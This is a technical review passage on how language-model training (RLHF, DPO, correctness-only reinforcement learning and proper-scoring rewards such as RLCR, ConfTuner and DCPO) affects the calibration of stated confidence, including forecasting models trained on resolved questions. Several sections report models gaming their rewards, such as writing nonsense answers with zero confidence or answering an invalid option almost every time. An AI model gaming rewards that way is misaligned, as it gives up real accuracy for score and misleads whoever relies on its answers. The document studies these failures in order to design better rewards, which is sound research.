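Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, studied the training stages separately and got a result that seems to show RLHF did not worsen calibration. They first tuned the base model LLaMA-7B on instructions paired with example responses. They then applied RLHF and measured the ECE of token probabilities on three tasks: predicting ordinary text, completing facts from Wikipedia and answering MMLU questions.

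Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and more passes through the data usually worsened it further. The later RLHF stage did not make it significantly worse, even after three passes.

The harm to calibration depended heavily on the training data. Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and responses that an OpenAI model generated from 175 seed tasks, did the most harm. Conversations that volunteers wrote for the OpenAssistant project did less harm in a comparison where Zhu and colleagues matched the two datasets in size. On MMLU, one pass through the OpenAssistant data even improved the base model's calibration. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca is too repetitive, and when they mapped responses by meaning, Alpaca's did cluster more tightly.

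Supervised fine-tuning can harm calibration even though it minimizes log loss. Three passes through a small, repetitive dataset can lower the loss on that dataset while making predictions on other text worse.

Zhu and colleagues' finding that RLHF did little harm to calibration is weaker than it looks, because they trained only a LoRA add-on at that stage and left the original weights unchanged. LoRA may have prevented harm by limiting how much the model could change. In their own instruction-tuning experiments, extra passes through the data with LoRA often changed ECE by only about 0.001, while full fine-tuning visibly worsened it. The RLHF stage also started from a model that Alpaca had already made miscalibrated, and it used preference rankings from GPT-4 rather than from people.

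Later work mostly points to preference optimization as the source of overconfidence. This agrees with the three-way Mistral comparison, in which only the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) follows Llama-3.1-8B through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and DPO, finds significant overconfidence after DPO, and attributes it to preference collapse. Further fine-tuning on the task reduced the overconfidence. However, if developers pushed that fine-tuning further to gain accuracy, they had to add an explicit penalty on calibration error to keep the model calibrated.

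*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) measures ECE during preference training, using the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia. ECE rose as training went on, but less so under a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. The test data were human comparisons of assistant replies, not factual questions, so this isn't direct evidence about factual confidence. The paper also proves that ECE can't rise by more than the average of $2\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence between the trained and starting models. A model that barely moves therefore can't lose much calibration, but the bound is too loose to predict the size of a loss. In the example where confidence rises from 0.7 to 0.945, the divergence is about 0.19 and the bound is about 1.2, which is above ECE's maximum of 1.

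More recent evidence also suggests that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trains Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, separately with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the reinforcement-learning method GRPO, using the same data each time. Supervised fine-tuning gave an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. GRPO also narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but only because accuracy rose. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests and included exercises in which the model judged its own answers, so the training was practice at calibration rather than ordinary instruction tuning.

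Whether either stage harms calibration seems to depend on how the training is done. Supervised fine-tuning harms it when the data are narrow and the model overfits them. Preference optimization tends to sharpen the model's probabilities even without overfitting, by an amount that depends on the reward and on how far training can move the model from its starting point.

### Reward models that favor high numbers

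If RLHF makes token probabilities reflect choices rather than confidence, one could instead ask the model how confident it is. Tian and colleagues tried this in 2023 with ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on three question-answering datasets. The confidence the models stated was typically better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the ECE.

This is useful advice for getting a confidence estimate from an RLHF model, but it doesn't show that RLHF leaves stated confidence unharmed. The comparison used two measures of confidence taken after training, and that training may have made one of them poor. Kim and Kang later found that changing the prompt can reverse such comparisons, which is another reason not to treat the result as a general rule.

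In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared the confidence that public models stated before and after human-feedback training. They tested two before-and-after pairs, one trained with DPO and the other with PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. Each model answered questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The models used a fairly broad range of ratings before the training, but mostly ratings at the top of the scale afterwards.

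To find out why, Leng and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench, a set of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They explained a confidence scale in the prompt and added a random score to the end of each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

In the most controlled version of the test, reward models compared two copies of the same response that differed only in the confidence score. They consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, for both better and worse responses. When Leng and colleagues attached high scores to the worse responses and low scores to the better ones, the reward models chose the worse response much more often than they did without scores. A DPO model, which acts as its own reward model, showed the same bias.

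Since the scores were random and the answers identical, quality can't explain the reward models' preference. Human raters may not share that preference, though. Preference datasets seldom contain confidence scores or prompts that ask for them, so the reward models probably learned the preference from tone or some other pattern and applied it to the scores.

### What happens when this reward model trains a model

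Leng and colleagues then trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. They report that ordinary PPO worsened the calibration of stated confidence, but their figures don't support this for Llama3-8B. They tested it on six datasets, both with direct answers and with step-by-step reasoning, and ECE was lower after ordinary PPO in nine of the twelve cases. For Mistral-7B, most of the changes in ECE were smaller than 0.02.

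A rise in accuracy explains part of this. With reasoning, Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 55% to 74% after PPO, and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If stated confidence was above accuracy throughout, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which was about 98% before PPO and over 99% after it. In that case, ECE fell because accuracy rose, since confidence did not fall.

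Under ordinary PPO, the reward model also had few statements of confidence to score, because the training prompts didn't ask for them. Leng and colleagues ran a second version with the same reward model but asked for confidence in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. After this version, ECE for Llama3-8B was higher than before RLHF in nine of the twelve cases. On TruthfulQA with direct answers, average stated confidence, by the same calculation, was about 87% before RLHF, 89% after ordinary PPO and 99% after PPO with the added requests. Accuracy was between 41% and 47% in all three.

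The added requests also made the stated confidence scores less informative. On the science questions in SciQ, AUROC fell from 0.61 before RLHF to 0.50, which is no better than chance. Comparing PPO with and without these requests gives better evidence for the mechanism than comparing ordinary PPO with the starting model, because it changes whether the reward model scores stated confidence while keeping the reward model the same.

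### Two repairs

Leng and colleagues propose two repairs, and neither needs an answer key. The first, PPO-M, changes the reward model. They fine-tune it on responses with random high and low scores, so that it learns to prefer a high score on the response people chose and a low score on the response they rejected. If $R$ is the reward, the loss for each pair is

$$-\ln\sigma\bigl(R_{\text{chosen, high}} - R_{\text{chosen, low}}\bigr) - \ln\sigma\bigl(R_{\text{rejected, low}} - R_{\text{rejected, high}}\bigr),$$

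where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference.

The other repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score. It removes the stated confidence $s$ (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1) from the response, obtains the reward $\hat r$ for what remains, and compares this with a running average $\Delta$ of recent rewards. The final reward is

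$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5).$$

If a response scores 1 point above average, a stated confidence of 100% adds 1 point and a stated confidence of 0% subtracts 1 point. If it scores 1 point below average, 100% subtracts 1 point and 0% adds 1 point.

The table gives the ECE of Llama3-8B's stated confidence when it answered directly.

| Dataset | Before RLHF | Ordinary PPO | PPO with confidence requests | PPO-M | PPO-C |
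|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

Both repairs gave a lower ECE than either form of ordinary PPO on every dataset, and a lower ECE than the model had before RLHF. They had little effect on general ability. On MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, the Llama model scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. So preference training doesn't have to make stated confidence less accurate, and can make it more accurate if the reward model stops favoring high confidence regardless of answer quality.

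The repaired models were still far from calibrated on hard tasks. When Llama3-8B had to answer GSM8K problems without working through them, it got about 10% right after PPO-C, and its ECE of 0.80 means it was about 90% confident on average. On CommonsenseQA, PPO-C cut ECE from 0.173 to 0.046 compared with ordinary PPO, but AUROC barely changed, from 0.582 to 0.584. The model's confidence had dropped to about the right level on average, but it was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

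PPO-C also isn't a proper scoring rule. Its adjustment is linear in $s$, so the best stated confidence is 100% when the expected reward is above the running average and 0% when it is below. Scoring forecasts by absolute error has the same flaw. The running average is also based on reward model scores rather than correctness, so a correct answer can fall below it. PPO-C reduced overconfidence in these experiments, but fully optimizing its reward would not produce a calibrated model.

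A version for DPO, called CDPO, adds the PPO-M loss to the usual DPO loss and had larger effects in some cases. Compared with an ordinary DPO version of Mistral-7B that answered directly, it cut ECE from 0.291 to 0.104 on TruthfulQA and from 0.177 to 0.051 on CommonsenseQA, and raised AUROC from 0.57 to 0.62 on both. But some of the improvement came from the extra training data. When Leng and colleagues trained the same DPO model on those data without the confidence terms, ECE fell to 0.212 on TruthfulQA and 0.116 on CommonsenseQA. On SciQ, that control had an ECE of 0.015, much lower than CDPO's 0.097.

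### What is known about current models

There is little direct evidence about calibration in the latest models. In a September 2026 position paper with no new experiments, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that instruction tuning and RLHF still degrade it. The evidence they cite for the effect of RLHF is the 2023 GPT-4 report, which compared calibration before and after RLHF. None of the nine recent model reports they reviewed has the information needed to repeat that comparison.

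Other causes of overconfidence may matter more now. One is the chat format, since instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies it. Another is sycophancy, where a model adjusts its confidence to agree with the user. A third is benchmark scoring. Most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing, even when the guess is unlikely to be right. Developers who train for high scores on these benchmarks reward guessing, whether or not they use human feedback.

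A model that tends to guess can still be well calibrated, though. It would be perfectly calibrated if it guessed on every question it didn't know, gave each guess 20% confidence, and got 20% of them right. And since many models are trained on both human preferences and checkable answers, a tendency to guess doesn't show which kind of training caused it.

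## Scoring a model's stated confidence against known answers

Plain reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence it states, so it doesn't make the model calibrated.

Suppose a model can't tell the questions in a large group apart, and answer A is right for 70% of them and answer B for the other 30%. If the model gives A with probability $\pi$, its expected reward is

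$$0.7\pi + 0.3(1-\pi) = 0.3 + 0.4\pi.$$

This is a straight line, so the reward is highest at $\pi=1$. The model then gives A with a token probability of 100%, but it's right 70% of the time.

### How much overconfidence correctness rewards cause

There is good evidence that correctness rewards raise confidence, but the evidence that they raise ECE is mixed. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On one competition test, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

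Accuracy rose too, from 49.0% to 60.4% across five maths benchmarks, and the ECE of token probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248. Ma and colleagues emphasize a measure that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence.

Correctness-only training had little effect on calibration when confidence was measured by how much a model's sampled answers agreed in meaning. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama, a Qwen and a Mistral model on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining facts from several paragraphs. After correctness-only training, average ECE on four datasets went from 0.173 to 0.186 for Llama, from 0.259 to 0.258 for Qwen and from 0.201 to 0.206 for Mistral.

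Training with a correctness reward can reduce calibration error if accuracy rises faster than confidence. The risk of overconfidence is greater on unfamiliar questions, where confidence may rise without any gain in accuracy.

### Subtracting the assigned probability

A small change to the reward makes a model calibrated when it chooses from a fixed list of options. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward of $c_a - p_a$, where $p_a$ is the probability the model gave its chosen option, and $c_a$ is 1 if that option was right and 0 if not. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.1 and a wrong one scores −0.9.

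The simplest form of reinforcement learning samples an option $a$ and moves the model's parameters in the direction of the reward times $\nabla \ln p_a$. Since $p_a \nabla \ln p_a = \nabla p_a$, the average step is

$$\sum_a p_a(c_a-p_a)\nabla\ln p_a=\sum_a(c_a-p_a)\nabla p_a=-\tfrac12\nabla\sum_a(p_a-c_a)^2.$$

This is half the negative gradient of the Brier score, summed over the options. Without the subtraction, the average step is $\sum_a c_a\nabla p_a$, which just raises the probability of the right option, as in the straight-line example.

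If the right option is known, one can also minimize the Brier score directly, which has the same optimum and avoids sampling noise. Antunes and colleagues do this, but consider reinforcement learning better when one observes only the chosen option's result.

*SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) compared supervised and reinforcement learning on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that returns a probability for each listed option. Direct training on the log and Brier scores gave 72.0% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.093. Outcome-only reinforcement learning after a short supervised warm-up gave 71.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.076. The standard deviation of ECE across three training runs was 0.012 to 0.015, so the difference in calibration may be noise.

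Subtracting $p_a$ is impractical for a model that reasons before it answers, because the answer's total probability is a sum over the vast number of reasoning texts that could lead to it. Such a model can instead state its confidence, and the reward can score the stated value.

### How RLCR rewards accuracy and candor

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

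$$R = c-(q-c)^2.$$

A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99, and a wrong one scores -0.81. At zero confidence, both right and wrong answers score 0.

Suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The expected Brier score is $p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$, so the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p-p(1-p)-(q-p)^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

For any answer, the model does best to state a confidence of $q=p$, which earns it an expected reward of $p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. If its two candidate answers have a 60% and a 30% chance of being right, and it states its confidence honestly, it earns an expected reward of 0.36 for the first and 0.09 for the second.

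The correctness term is essential. Under the Brier penalty alone, an answer with probability $p$ of being correct earns an expected reward of at best $-p(1-p)$, which is zero whether the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. A model could therefore get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it did this, and its accuracy and calibration error both fell to zero.

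The correctness term must also be large enough that an answer more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward, and the smallest weight that ensures this is 1. If a right answer earned only 0.5 before the Brier penalty, the best expected reward for an answer with probability $p$ of being right would be $0.5p-p(1-p)$, which is negative for any $p$ between 0 and 0.5. On any question the model had less than an even chance of getting right, it would then score higher by giving a nonsense answer with zero confidence, for a reward of 0, than by making an honest attempt.

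### Why the log score can reward wrong answers

Replacing the Brier penalty with the log score keeps the incentive to state an honest confidence, but it can destroy the incentive to answer correctly. With honest confidence, the expected reward becomes

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

At $p=0.5$ the expected reward is $0.5-0.693$, or about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model scores higher by giving one whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

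Doubling the reward for correctness lowers this threshold to about 31%, but no finite weight removes it, because the log penalty has no upper limit.

Damani and colleagues compared the Brier penalty with the log score on a guessing game. Each prompt showed up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options, and the model had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer, −1, with zero confidence. The model reached 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02 when trained with the Brier penalty. With the log score, it soon answered −1 almost every time, and its accuracy was zero.

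However, the log score did not cause a collapse on HotpotQA. The log version had 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for the Brier version. The guessing game's prompt described the escape route explicitly, which probably made it much easier for the model to find during training.

### RLCR's results

In the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. One set of runs used 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They kept both relevant paragraphs in a third of the questions, removed one from another third and removed both from the rest, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. Another set of runs used 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers.

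They tested the HotpotQA models on six other datasets, covering trivia, maths, science and common sense, and the maths models on five. The table also includes a classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right.

| Trained on | Method | Accuracy, familiar task | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
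| HotpotQA | Starting model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Maths | Starting model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Maths | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
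| Maths | Correctness only, with classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Maths | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The correctness-only model trained on HotpotQA stated nearly 100% confidence in everything. Its accuracy and ECE add up to about 1 both on HotpotQA and elsewhere, as they would if confidence were always 100%, and its AUROC is 0.50, as it would be for any constant confidence. The starting model was already about 93% confident on average, so ECE fell on HotpotQA, where accuracy rose by 23 points. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

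RLCR kept nearly all of the accuracy gained from training and had much lower calibration error. It also improved discrimination, which a uniform cut in confidence could not have done. Wang and colleagues' Brier reward had not raised AUROC for Qwen3-8B. When Damani and colleagues repeated their own experiment on that model, AUROC after RLCR was 0.58 on HotpotQA and 0.71 elsewhere, compared with 0.53 and 0.62 after correctness-only training.

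In that repeat, correctness-only training changed ECE by no more than 0.02. With OLMo-2-7B-Instruct as the starting model, ECE on other datasets was 0.48 before and after correctness-only training, and 0.20 after RLCR. RLCR's advantage is therefore more consistent than the harm from correctness-only training.

RLCR also prompts the model to analyze its uncertainty, which could improve calibration by itself. Damani and colleagues therefore tested models with and without the analysis. Adding it to the correctness-only model at test time lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the RLCR model raised ECE only from 0.03 to 0.09, so most of the gain came from training.

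RLCR's calibration is still poor outside the training task, with an ECE of 0.21. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several mutually exclusive answers. When Damani and colleagues sampled different answers to a question and added up their confidences, the totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on other datasets.

Yu and colleagues also trained their three models with RLCR and found smaller gains. Average ECE on their four datasets was 0.173 for Llama, 0.259 for Qwen and 0.201 for Mistral before training, using sampled agreement as the confidence measure, and 0.163, 0.199 and 0.184 after RLCR, using stated confidence. Because the measures differ, a user can use the comparison to decide which number to trust, but it doesn't show how much RLCR improved the models' stated confidence.

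### Training only the confidence token

*ConfTuner* avoids reinforcement learning. The model answers a question and begins to state its confidence, and the method reads the probability $w_i$ that it gives to each whole percentage $i$ from 0 to 100. The loss is the average Brier score over the numbers it might write:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i\left(c-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model writes $i$% with probability $w_i$, the expected loss is $p(1-p)+\sum_i w_i(i/100-p)^2$. This is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the whole percentage closest to $p$. For example, a model with a 66.7% chance of being right should always write 67%.

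ConfTuner applies its loss to the confidence token after the model has written its answer, so the model can't lower the loss by choosing a wrong answer on purpose. ConfTuner therefore doesn't need a correctness term. It also needs only 2,000 HotpotQA questions, with one response each.

Training on HotpotQA with a proper loss reduced average expected calibration error (ECE) over HotpotQA and four other datasets from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral-8B. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average fell only from 0.378 to 0.287, and ECE on HotpotQA was still 0.421 after training. Calibrated confidence minimizes a proper loss, but training may stop far short of that minimum.

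In another experiment, the trained Llama model estimated whether GPT-4o's answers were right. Its estimates had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. So a calibrated confidence estimate can come from a different model than the one that gave the answer. The separate classifier in Damani and colleagues' experiments is another example, and it distinguished right from wrong answers better than RLCR did on familiar maths problems.

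### Separating the gradients for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that using a single reward for both accuracy and calibration makes the two goals conflict. An overconfident model can lower its average confidence by making its high-confidence responses rarer. If those responses are right more often than the others, accuracy falls too. They prove that, under these conditions, the gradient that improves calibration points partly against the one that improves accuracy.

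The proof has a gap. It treats accuracy as fixed when it differentiates the calibration error, although raising accuracy would also bring an overconfident model closer to calibration. If the error is the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy, the proof has the two gradients' inner product proportional to

$$-\mathrm{Cov}(\text{correctness},\text{confidence}).$$

Including the missing effect changes this to

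$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{correctness})-\mathrm{Cov}(\text{correctness},\text{confidence}),$$

which can't be negative when confidence lies between 0 and 1. The conflict then disappears.

Another reason RLCR could still weaken learning on hard problems is that being right adds less reward when the model states low confidence. At a fixed stated confidence $q$, a right answer scores $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one scores $-q^2$, a difference of $2q$. That difference is 1.8 points at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%.

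Ma and colleagues' results roughly fit this pattern. When they asked both models to state their confidence, the model trained with RLCR was slightly more accurate than the one trained only on correctness on the three easier maths benchmarks. It was less accurate on the two hardest, scoring 32.8% against 40.0% on the 2024 edition of the AIME competition and 24.1% against 28.3% on the 2025 edition. But each edition has only 30 problems, so the larger gap is about two problems. Standard GRPO also rescales rewards within each group of responses, which may cancel part of the effect.

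DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization) uses a correctness reward to train only the reasoning and answer tokens, and a calibration reward to train only the confidence tokens. The target for the stated confidence is halfway between the response's own correctness and the share of right answers among eight responses to the same question. Averaging over the group makes the signal less noisy.

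The table gives averages over the five maths benchmarks for Qwen3-8B. The correctness-only row uses stated confidence, and accuracy was 60.4% when the prompt did not ask for a confidence level.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate gradients | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO's advantage over RLCR is mostly in accuracy. This was also true of the larger Qwen3-14B, where accuracy averaged about 64% for both DCPO and correctness-only training and 60% for RLCR, while ECE was about 0.14 for both DCPO and RLCR. The last row of the table supports separating the gradients. But RLCR doesn't separate them either, and its ECE is much lower than in that row, so something else about DCPO's reward must matter when one reward trains the whole response.

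DCPO penalizes the absolute rather than the squared distance from its target, which is likely a weakness. Suppose 70% of the model's attempts at a question succeed, and it can't distinguish right attempts from wrong ones. The target is then 0.85 for right attempts and 0.35 for wrong ones. Average absolute error is lowest at a stated confidence of 0.85, so the reward favors overconfidence. Average squared error would be lowest at the calibrated value, which is the average target, $0.7\times0.85+0.3\times0.35=0.70$.

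Damani and colleagues instead separated the two kinds of training in time. They took a model that had finished correctness-only training and used a Brier reward to train only its analysis and confidence. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.0%, about the same as RLCR's, but its ECE was 0.08 instead of 0.03, and its AUROC was 0.53 instead of 0.69. Training in two stages therefore protects accuracy, but it seems to make the model's stated confidence less calibrated and worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

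### Comparisons from one starting model

Damani and colleagues' comparison isolates the effect of adding a scored confidence to a correctness reward. The starting model, questions and learning algorithm are the same, and testing with and without analysis accounts for much of the difference in prompts. However, the correctness-only model never practiced writing a confidence, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the Brier score from that of practice.

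It also can't show whether scored outcomes are better for calibration than human preferences, because neither version trains on preferences. That would require training one copy of a model on human comparisons and another on scored answers to the same prompts, then comparing both with the original. None of the experiments above does this. *Know When You're Wrong* compared training methods on the same task data, but it didn't compare human preferences with outcomes.

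The closest comparison is in ConfTuner, which retrained its three starting models with LACIE, an earlier method that learns from preference pairs favoring answers that are right and confident, or wrong and unconfident. Average ECE after LACIE was 0.239 for Llama, 0.340 for Qwen and 0.368 for Ministral, each higher than ConfTuner's. However, a model rather than people judged which responses sounded confident, and the preferences already depended on which answers were right.

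## Training models on resolved forecasting questions

A maths problem has one right answer, so a model's uncertainty about it comes only from what the model doesn't know. Real events also involve chance, so even a well-informed forecaster may only be able to say that a bill has a 70% chance of passing, even though it will either pass or fail. In most forecasting experiments, the probability is also the model's whole answer, whereas in RLCR the model gives an answer and then states its confidence in it.

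Waiting for events to happen would make training slow, so researchers usually train models on resolved questions, whose answers they already know. This works because a model's training data contains little information about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date of the latest text in that data. For example, researchers can train a model to forecast an election held after that date, even though they already know the result.

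### The procedure

Most of the experiments follow the same steps:

1. Choose events with outcomes that became known after the model's knowledge cutoff, and turn each into a question, such as whether a football team will win on a given date.
2. Pick a prediction date before the outcome, and give the model only news from before that date.
3. Sample several responses to the question, usually four or eight, each with some reasoning and a final probability.
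4. Score each probability against the outcome with a proper score.
5. Update the model so that responses scoring above the group's average become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the model gives four forecasts for an event with a true chance of 0.6. The table shows how far each forecast's Brier reward (the negative of the Brier score) is above or below the group's average.

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average over many such events |
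|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.115 | +0.185 | +0.005 |
| 0.6 | −0.025 | +0.075 | +0.015 |
| 0.7 | +0.045 | −0.055 | +0.005 |
| 0.8 | +0.095 | −0.205 | −0.025 |

The update after any single event favors either the highest or the lowest forecast, so updates favor the right forecast, 0.6, only on average.

### Keeping later information out

Leakage occurs when information from after the prediction date reaches the model. It makes test results look too good and can distort training. If news articles given to the model hint at the outcome, confident forecasts score well, and the model learns to be more confident than is justified when the outcome is unknown.

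Several reports in 2024 described language models as close to superforecasters, the best human forecasters. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the flaws that later analyses found in these studies. Some had samples too small to support their claims. Others tested models on events from before their training cutoff, which the models could remember, or let the search results include documents from after the outcome.

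A web search limited by date can still reveal later information, because publishers update old articles and search rankings reflect later events. To avoid this, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, took their news from an archive of fixed monthly snapshots and used only articles from at least a month before the question resolved.

A question can also reveal its own answer. Chandak and colleagues had one language model write questions from about 248,000 news articles and another check them. Over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer. The second model rewrote or rejected about 90% of these, and a text search removed the rest. When the team trained a model on 30,000 questions without this cleaning, its forecasts got worse, perhaps because it had learned to rely on hints in the questions.

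A less obvious kind of leakage comes from selecting only questions that have already resolved. Suppose researchers in March collect every resolved question of the form "Will this happen by December?". Nearly all the answers will be yes, because a no can't be final until December. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) avoided this by testing only on questions that were due to close before they built the dataset. They also dated every test prediction after the last training outcome, and used OpenAI's o3 to find and exclude questions whose news stories contained information from after the prediction date.

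A model's knowledge cutoff can be uncertain. The developer of the open Qwen3 models published no cutoff, and Chandak and colleagues found that the models gave inconsistent dates when asked. The team therefore tested only on events from May 2025 onwards, after the model weights were released.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these problems by training on questions that the model answers before the events happen. Each evening the system asks about events due the next day, stores the responses, and looks up the outcomes 24 hours later. The drawback is that the questions must resolve quickly. Even then, the system discarded about 36% of them because it couldn't find an outcome in time.

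### Results before and after training

Two of the experiments give exact Brier scores and ECEs for yes-or-no questions. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues used questions from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called Foresight Learning on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and on questions generated by a language model. Both papers come mainly from the company Lightning Rod Labs.

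| Starting model | Test questions | Brier before | Brier after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.089 | 0.062 |
| Qwen3-32B | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.218 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-32B | 500 generated | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.173 | 0.060 |

The Polymarket experiment used 10,000 questions from the market and 100,000 generated ones, with the negative Brier score as the reward. The "after" figures come from combining seven forecasts per question, so training doesn't account for all of the improvement. A single forecast from a model trained on only the 10,000 market questions had a Brier score of 0.199 and an ECE of 0.067. OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202 and 0.093. Polymarket's prices scored better than any of the models, at 0.151 and 0.043.

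Foresight Learning trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 generated questions, using the log score. The results after training come from single forecasts. As a control, the team asked the model without forecasting training for seven forecasts per question and took the median. The median had a slightly higher ECE than a single forecast on both test sets, so repeated sampling can't explain the improvement in calibration. Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times as large, had ECEs of 0.191 and 0.170 on the two sets without forecasting training.

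Some of the remaining error is due to chance. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an ECE above zero on a small test set, because the share of events that happen in each bin varies randomly. Using ten bins and the Brier scores in the table, I estimate that chance alone could produce an ECE of up to about 0.03 on 1,265 questions, 0.05 on 500 and 0.06 on 293. The trained Qwen3-32B was therefore close to the best calibration that could be measured on the generated questions, but probably not on Metaculus.

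OpenForecaster, the model that Chandak and colleagues trained from Qwen3-8B, answers open-ended questions such as who will become Ukraine's next prime minister. It gives a name or short phrase and the probability that this is right. The training set had about 52,000 questions from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards for the open-ended questions:

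- **Accuracy only.** This hurt calibration so much that the model scored worse than if it had stated zero confidence every time.
- **The RLCR reward.** Chandak and colleagues call this "Brier only", although it already includes a reward for being right. Calibration improved, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time.
- **The RLCR reward plus accuracy.** This gave the highest accuracy without losing the gain in calibration, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

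If a model reports its confidence honestly, its expected RLCR reward is $p^2$ for an answer with probability $p$ of being right, so replacing an answer that has a 5% chance of being right with one that has a 10% chance adds only 0.0075. The extra accuracy term raises the expected reward to $p+p^2$, and the same improvement then adds 0.0575. Honest reporting is still optimal because the extra term doesn't depend on the stated confidence.

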